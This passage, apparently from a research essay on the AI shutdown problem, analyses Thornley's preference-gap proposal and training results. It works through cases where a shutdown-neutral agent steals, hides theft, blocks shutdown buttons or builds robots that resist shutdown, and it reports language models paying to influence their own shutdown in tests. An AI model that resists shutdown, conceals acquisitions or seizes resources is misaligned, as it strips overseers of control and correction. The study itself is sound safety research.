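| Total in a one-step life | $1 | $2 |
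| Total in a two-step life | $101 | $102 |
| Expected total | $100 | $3 |

The neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more than working for either length of time it might run before shutdown. An ordinary maximiser would work, because the threat of shutdown deters it from taking resources that people don't want it to have. Neutrality removes this deterrent. In the earlier example, the machine would not try to acquire wire if the risk of losing the plant was too high. If failure leads only to shutdown, a neutral machine will try at any risk of failure short of certainty.

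It would be hard to remove this recklessness while keeping neutrality. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down. It can earn $2 by carrying on, or earn $1 and use the rest of its time to block the shutdown button. With the same probabilities as before, carrying on is the same lottery as Steal, and blocking the button is the same lottery as Work. An agent that considers only money and length must treat the two choices alike, so it will either steal in the earlier case or resist shutdown in this one.

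Thornley accepts that the theft is a drawback, but replies that the agent still lets people shut it down and retrain it. If they train it to dislike illegal acts enough to reduce the value of stealing from 2 to 0 in the first timestep, Work becomes better at both lengths. He thinks designers need to get only POST right at the first critical attempt, and can then correct the agent's other preferences as often as they like. This is a good answer when the damage is reversible, such as when the user can return stolen money. It is weaker for large acquisitions, because an agent could do permanent harm with the resources before anyone stopped it.

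Neutrality also leaves the agent with reasons to protect itself and its property from anything other than shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as the agent's receipt of a particular signal, so a robot that breaks down has not reached the end of its trajectory. In his example, a litter-collecting robot will receive the signal at the fifth timestep. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of getting four useful timesteps or none, an average of two. Waiting for a gap in the traffic takes one timestep but leaves three useful ones, so the robot waits.

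The same reasoning applies to the machine's wire. If the owner takes the wire away without sending the shutdown signal, the machine will make fewer paperclips over a lifetime of the same length. This gives it a reason to stop him, so he should shut the machine down before collecting the wire.

How people respond to theft can also affect whether the machine hides what it takes. Suppose stealing some wire would add four paperclips in the second timestep, and hiding the theft would mean making one fewer paperclip in the first. If people always respond to open theft by shutting the machine down, then it still has the wire in any life that lasts two timesteps, so open theft is better by one paperclip at both lengths. But suppose people usually leave the machine running and confiscate the wire, so that after an open theft it keeps the wire in only a quarter of two-step lives. Open theft then gains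 0 paperclips at the first length and an average of 1 at the second, while hidden theft gains −1 and 3. If both lengths are measured on the same scale, hidden theft totals 2 and open theft totals 1, so the machine hides the theft.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and either way you would be better off with the money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone demands $10 to protect your car while you are away. You should pay because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't making the same mistake.

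This reply defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad is also concerned about its performance. He describes a small grid in which an agent collects coins for two timesteps, or for five if it presses a button. A standard agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. An agent trained for POST picks between the two lengths at random, however many more coins the longer life would offer. He calls the loss a "safety tax" and thinks designers should have better evidence of shutdown resistance before they accept it. The loss comes from how the agent chooses between lengths of life, and at either length the agent still collects as many coins as it can.

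### Cases where resisting is not costly

In Thornley's Paperclip Factory example, a neutral agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only button that can shut the agent down. Resisting shutdown this way uses no resources that could have gone to making paperclips, so ReSIC is false and the agent may build there. Thornley replies that this resistance is accidental. The agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else, so people can solve the problem by installing several shutdown mechanisms that the agent is unlikely to block all at once.

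Having several shutdown mechanisms offers less protection as the agent acquires more resources. If the agent has an independent 10% chance of blocking each of three mechanisms, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking all three. If its factories spread until each chance is 50%, that rises to 1 in 8. The chances are also unlikely to remain independent, because one large factory could cover every button on the site. Resource acquisition can therefore make shutdown harder even if the agent has no interest in preventing it.

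An agent could also build other agents to help with production, and these might resist shutdown. Thornley expects it to copy itself, since copying is easy and the copies would be neutral too. To make capable helpers that were not neutral, it would probably need to train them, and it would then have its own problem of getting them to do what it wants.

Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested a different kind of exception, in which survival is evidence about something the agent cares about. In Thornley's version, Evidence of Power, Allow again gives 1 paperclip in a one-step life and 3 in a two-step life. But if the agent resists and reaches the second timestep, it will conclude that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips there. Resisting gives 0 paperclips in a one-step life and 10 in a two-step life, so Neutrality no longer rules it out. With equal scales, Neutrality+ favours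 resisting, by 10 to 4.

He expects such cases to cause little trouble. If the agent allows shutdown and people let it continue, this is good news for the agent too, because it suggests that they will tolerate what it does. He thinks this news will usually matter more than news about the agent's power, since agents will be less sure about people than about their own power. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is also even better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. He supposes that surviving after a feeble attempt leads the agent to expect 11 paperclips instead of 10, so it prefers that attempt, which raises its chance of a second timestep only from 10% to 10.01%. As the agent learns how powerful it is, it learns less from surviving, but resisting still uses up resources. People can add to this disadvantage, for instance by refusing to trade with agents that resist.

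A neutral agent may also build something that resists shutdown on its behalf, if it can do so before it learns how likely it is to keep running. Suppose an agent will earn $1 in each of its first two timesteps, and a coin toss will then determine its prospects for a third. If the coin lands heads, the agent will certainly have a third timestep but earn nothing in it. If it lands tails, the agent will have only a 20% chance of a third timestep, in which it would earn $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that would raise that 20% chance to 80%.

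The robot does not change the $2 the agent earns in a two-step life, but it makes more of the three-step lives profitable, so average earnings at that length rise from $2.50 to about $3.33. If the robot is free, Neutrality requires the agent to build it. If it costs $1, the agent won't build it under Neutrality+, because the sum of its average earnings at the two lengths would fall from $4.50 to about $3.33. The agent would stop building at a price of about 42 cents.

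Once the coin has landed, a neutral agent would not give anything up to resist, whatever the result. Its preference for the robot therefore depends on combining the two results in one lottery, which violates independence. Thornley acknowledges this violation, which means that no set of utility functions can represent all of a neutral agent's preferences over lotteries. He expects such robots to be expensive. He adds that if the agent does build one, it will do so in the cheapest way, which people will probably notice.

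### Gaps between different resource holdings

A designer might try to stop resource acquisition by adding a separate preference gap for resources. In our own version of this idea, the machine has no preference between outcomes in which it holds different amounts of wire, but prefers more paperclips when the amount of wire is the same. It might end up with a small or a large stock of wire, and it can spend some production time fetching more.

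| Stock of wire | Carry on | Fetch wire |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 paperclips (90% chance) | 9 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Large | 50 paperclips (10% chance) | 49 paperclips (90% chance) |
| Expected paperclips | 14 | 45 |

This choice has the same structure as the one between Allow and Resist. Fetching wire leaves the machine with one fewer paperclip whichever stock it ends up with, and the only benefit is that the large stock becomes more likely. ILPACS therefore implies that the machine carries on without fetching wire, even though fetching it would more than triple its expected output. A preferential gap between holdings can therefore block acquisition, just as a gap between lengths blocks resistance.

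What neutrality about resource holdings blocks depends on how the designer measures those holdings. If only the stock at the end of the week counts, the agent can buy and use up a hundred coils of wire by Friday and finish with the same stock as before. If only wire that the agent owns counts, it can rent wire or have another company hold it. Influence and knowledge are even harder to measure. A shutdown signal is much easier, because a trainer can record exactly when the agent receives it.

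The measure could also be too coarse. Suppose the designer wants to allow ordinary restocking, so she creates a gap only between holding up to 100 coils and holding more. Above the limit, the machine still prefers more wire to less. It has 80 coils and can carry on or bid for an entire warehouse of wire. If it carries on, it will make 10 paperclips if it stays within the limit, or 12 if an unexpected delivery takes it slightly over. If it bids, it will make 9 if the bid fails and 60 if it succeeds. Bidding is worse below the limit but much better above it, so Neutrality does not rule it out. With equal scales, a machine that satisfies the equivalent of Neutrality+ will bid, because the totals are 69 for bidding and 22 for carrying on.

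A separate gap for every amount of wire would avoid this problem, but the machine would then be much less useful. It would not spend time restocking when it ran low, or give anything up to keep the wire it had. If we replace "fetch wire" in the table with "lock the warehouse", and suppose that the lock reduces the chance of a burglary from 90% to 10%, the numbers stay the same and the machine leaves the door unlocked. An agent employed to make money would be even less useful, because its user's bank balance might count as a holding, and the agent would then have no preference about the balance it was supposed to increase.

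Preferential gaps between resource holdings would limit an agent's usefulness more than POST does. Thornley's agents can still invest, because they care about what they achieve in a life of any given length. An agent with gaps between holdings would refuse investments whose benefit comes from owning more equipment or supplies. People seldom need an agent to care intrinsically about how long it runs, but they often need it to obtain and look after resources.

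A designer who wants only to prevent some acquisitions may do better to make the agent averse to those in particular, as Thornley does with stealing. The agent can then still buy wire and lock the warehouse. But the aversion has to be large enough. A $2 aversion stops the agent from stealing when theft earns $2 and work earns $1, but it would not stop a theft that earned $6.

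## Evidence of preference gaps in trained systems

We stipulated that the wire-bending machine has preference gaps. To find out whether real systems have them, researchers have tried to train gaps into simple agents and language models, and have measured the preferences language models already show.

### Training agents to randomise over length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained agents to satisfy POST in gridworlds, small mazes where an agent moves one square at a time. In their main example, a run lasts four timesteps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or a coin worth 3 in a long one.

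An ordinary reward for collecting coins teaches the agent to press the button almost every time. Thornley and colleagues instead group 64 runs into a series and pay less for a length that the agent has already chosen often in that series. A coin of value *c* collected in run number *i* earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here *N* is the number of earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. If the first two runs were both short, *c*/*m* in the third run is multiplied by 0.9 for another short run and by about 1.11 for a long one. Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short run and a perfect long run equally rewarding before this factor is applied.

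The agent can't alternate between lengths, because it doesn't see what it did in earlier runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible. They call the scheme Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. If the agent chooses the long run with probability *p*, its neutrality is

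−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain choice. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. After 131,072 runs, the DReST agents averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, while agents with the ordinary reward averaged 0.199 and 0.936. A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing the less common length about 3% of the time.

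Trainers of more capable agents may not know the right value of *m*, so Thornley and colleagues left *m* out and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. An agent with a score of 0.5 can choose one length 89% of the time, but by their definition any random choice shows a lack of preference.

To show that this lack of preference is a gap, Thornley and colleagues compare three trajectories. Their agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between either of these and a short run with a coin worth 1. This matches the ice-cream example, with the short run in place of the pistachio. However, the choices came from different gridworlds, and they trained separate agents for each, so no single agent made all three choices. They expect that one agent would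 show this pattern, but they did not observe it.

### What carried over to larger agents and language models

Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents on many gridworlds and tested them on new ones, using two standard learning algorithms. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary-reward agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds.

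They also fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 written choices. In one choice, the model can shut down after 50,000 timesteps and deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or shut down after 100,000 timesteps and deliver one that scores 9 or 7. A model that satisfies POST should choose at random between the 5 and the 9 and avoid the other two. On new kinds of task, all four DReST models almost always chose the better work for the length they picked, and their neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88. Even a fair coin would average only about 0.90, because each neutrality score is based on just eight answers per question.

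A harder test was whether the models would accept lower scores on their work to influence when shutdown happens. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of early shutdown and a 35% chance of late shutdown. Its work would score 3 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can write a script that lowers the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but doing so takes 2 points off its score in either case. Writing the script would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent should still refuse, because its work would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

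| Model | Neutrality, ordinary training → DReST | Pays to influence shutdown | Pays when the expected gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

DReST was therefore much more successful at teaching the models to choose lengths at random than at teaching them not to give anything up for a longer life. Thornley's argument that POST keeps agents shutdownable also requires the second disposition, which he expects competent agents to have. The training moved the models' choices in the predicted direction, but in most answers on the main test they still gave something up for a longer life. They did so more often when the expected gain was larger, as we would expect if the expected score still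 influenced their choices.

The drop is probably not just added randomness. Randomness would pull the rates towards 50%, but Qwen and Granite fell below 50% when the gain was small. In other tests, the DReST models also still took gains of the kind that a neutral agent has reason to take. They influenced shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when this improved their work at one or both lengths and worsened it at neither. They also usually accepted a higher chance of early shutdown when this improved their work.

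The figures have changed since the first version. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported near-maximum neutrality for a language model, and another of their abstracts reported that a Qwen model's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30. On 7 October they announced that the order of the options had partly driven some earlier results. They had rerun the experiments with larger models, random option order and reasoning before each answer, and the table shows the new results. Almost all of the random choice between lengths now remains when the order is fixed.

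### Fitting one utility function to forced choices

Most research on language models' preferences concerns systems that nobody trained to have preference gaps. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, asked about each pair in both orders, and pooled the answers.

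They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent they take its preferences to be.

On this measure, coherence increased with scale. Larger models chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness, and their utilities for lotteries were closer to expected utilities. For the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled trios, and answers to open-ended questions named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models, and the resulting utilities correctly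 predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The paper questions whether such preferences also motivate behaviour.

These results show that one ranking summarises many of the models' answers, but they don't show that the ranking has no gaps. When a model must answer "A" or "B", neither answer can indicate a gap. A model could also be decisive about many pairs and still have gaps in a few, and those few may be the ones that matter.

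The fitted formula can make a preference gap look like a noisy utility. Suppose mint has an average utility of 0 and mint with chips has an average of 1, each with a spread of 0.2, while pistachio has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 10. The formula then predicts that mint with chips beats plain mint 99.98% of the time, while pistachio beats plain mint 52% of the time and mint with chips 48% of the time. Someone who has a preference gap between pistachio and both mint options, and picks at random between them, would produce almost the same data, so a good fit can't rule out a gap.

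### Wording, order and setting

Some near-even splits result from how researchers present the options. If a model always picks the first option, pooling both orders gives exactly 50%, even though its answers are not random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most models, but also that all but one of the open-weight models tested leaned towards the first option on the menu. Some didn't treat two identical portfolios alike. When a model consistently picks one of two identical portfolios, its choice reflects the layout of the menu rather than its values.

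The priorities a model expresses also depend on the setting. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. On average, about eight of the ten models shifted a given value's priority in the same direction. Random noise would not produce such a consistent shift. An observer who used only the questionnaire would therefore miss interpretations of the models' preferences that better fit their concrete choices.

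*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found near-even choices between care and fairness and suggested that they may reflect a tension between compassion and justice. This could be right, but a model that ranked the two exactly equal would produce the same split.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a description of someone's preferences that leaves two bundles incomparable. In one follow-up, the two models tested almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question with a definite answer. This tests reasoning about someone else's preferences, but it suggests that even when a model is allowed to answer "can't decide", its failure to report a gap in its own preferences would be weak evidence that it has none.

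Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also study judgments about other people. They ask models how much a person would pay for each of two items, and what payment would make the person indifferent to exchanging one for the other. This payment should equal the difference between the first two amounts. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. An assistant that relies on such a function to act for its user may therefore apply a rate of exchange that the user doesn't have.

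### Several orderings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a single noisy ranking can explain a model's inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people whom a runaway car might kill. They varied the wording and the order of the options.

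The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If X beats Y at least half the time, and Y beats Z at least half the time, X must beat Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Any single ranking satisfies this condition if every option is equally noisy. The ice-cream eater violates it. The eater always picks mint with chips over plain mint, and picks at random between plain mint and pistachio. The condition therefore requires the eater to always pick mint with chips over pistachio, but the eater still picks between them at random.

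All seven models violated the condition on all four tasks, even with the wording and order fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a cycle, not a preference gap. The violations are therefore evidence against a single ranking with equal noise in every comparison, but they don't show what structure the preferences have instead.

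Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several complete rankings, chosen at random. The wire-bending machine would then sometimes answer as a paperclip maker and sometimes as a staple maker, as it does under Williams's Randomize rule.

The measure used to count rankings gives 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 if one of the two accounts for 90% of the answers. Scores range from 1 to 4.9. On the runaway-car task, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 4.89 and Gemma 4 31B scored 1.00, but Gemma scored 3.12 on jokes. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less reliable at five.

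These numbers aren't reliable counts of a model's goals. OLMo 3 7B scored 4.86 for city populations, which have only one correct ranking, so its several rankings are presumably different guesses about the facts. Some of the rankings in the moral task could likewise reflect different ways of reading the question. Eight of the 28 combinations of model and task scored 1.00 despite violating the condition, so mixed rankings can't easily explain all the inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

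### The sweetening test

A more direct way to find a preference gap is to take two options, A and B, that a model chooses about equally often, improve A slightly, and test whether the near-even split persists. Philosophers call the improvement a sweetening. A model that is indifferent between A and B should reliably choose the improved version, A+, over B, while a model with a preference gap may still choose each about equally often.

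The test should confirm that the model reliably picks A+ over A, because a noisy but indifferent model would also stay near 50% between A+ and B if the improvement were negligible. It should also improve B in the same way, since the noisy pistachio example shows that sweetening only one side can be misleading. In that example, an improvement large enough to make pistachio with nuts reliably beat plain pistachio despite the noise would also make it reliably beat mint. With a preference gap, each improved flavour can reliably beat its own plain version without reliably beating the other flavour.

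| Explanation of an even split between A and B | A+ against B | B+ against A |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A+ | B+ |
| One ranking with equal noise | Nearly always A+ | Nearly always B+ |
| One ranking, with B much noisier than A | May stay near even | Nearly always B+ |
| Preferential gap or indeterminate goal, with random choice | May stay near even | May stay near even |

The last row covers both a gap and an indeterminate goal, because the test can't separate them. It also covers a mixture of complete rankings like the one Chawla and colleagues describe. A researcher would have to report the results for each order of the options separately, since a habit of picking the first option could otherwise look like random choice.

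No published study appears to have run this full test on a language model. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) come closest in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. For each pairing of an outcome with an alternative, they counted a model as coherent if it never chose the outcome less often as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 was coherent on 41.3% of pairings without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with scale.

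This measure doesn't isolate gaps, because a rate that stayed at exactly 50% for all seven versions would pass, and so would one that climbed steadily from 10% to 90%. If a model with a gap chose each answer at random with equal odds, its rate would fall at some point by chance in about 99.8% of comparisons, and the measure would count the gap as incoherence. Ajayi and colleagues also set the models to give their most probable answer each time, which removes most of the randomness, so a 50% rate in their data may mean that a model picked the option in the same position in both orders.

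Their design could still support a sweetening test. Researchers could look for outcomes whose better versions reliably beat the worse ones but remain near 50% against some alternative, and then improve the alternative as well. They would need to sample varied answers and keep results for the two presentation orders separate. The DReST models would be good subjects, since their training is meant to produce this pattern. In the data-analysis example, a model picks at random between the short life that scores 5 and the long one that scores 9, and it avoids the long life that scores 7. A sweetening test would add a check on whether the model still picks at random between the short life that scores 5 and the long one that scores 7 when those are its only options.

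### The size of the admissible set

None of these measurements gives the number of a system's admissible utility functions. The number of rankings cannot stand in for it, because some rankings may reflect guesses rather than goals, and because a gap makes weighted averages of the functions admissible too. The limit on acceptable risk also depends on how much the functions differ, and the forced-choice experiments mostly measure how reliably a model picks one option, not how much risk it would take to get it.

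The data are better suited to testing whether the readings agree about a particular choice. Suppose each answer comes from one reading, chosen at random. If a model picks X over Y in all 20 of 20 independent answers, we can be 95% confident that readings favouring Y account for less than about 14% of its answers. To get this below 1%, we would need about 300 unanimous answers. Even then, a reading that never affects the test answers could still affect what the model does elsewhere.

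The evidence about power is much less precise. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and found that non-coercive power had a moderate positive correlation with the models' utilities. Larger models tended to be more strongly opposed to coercive power. A correlation across many outcomes doesn't show that any particular gain in power is better on every reading of a model's preferences. The opposition to coercion does suggest that using force makes a gain worse on some readings, so an observer shouldn't assume that every reading favours a gain that requires force.

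An observer also has to decide what the tested choices imply about untested ones. Thorstad discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which training doesn't constrain an agent's goals at all in situations it never encountered, so every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. For almost any new resource gain, an admissible set built this way would contain a reading that opposes it. Thorstad objects that trained systems learn general features of situations, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. This is a good reason to exclude many of the readings, but the shifts between questionnaires and concrete conflicts show that a model can still answer similar questions differently. An engineer who wants to predict whether a model will buy more computing power should therefore test it on real purchases, with the costs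 and alternatives it will face in use.
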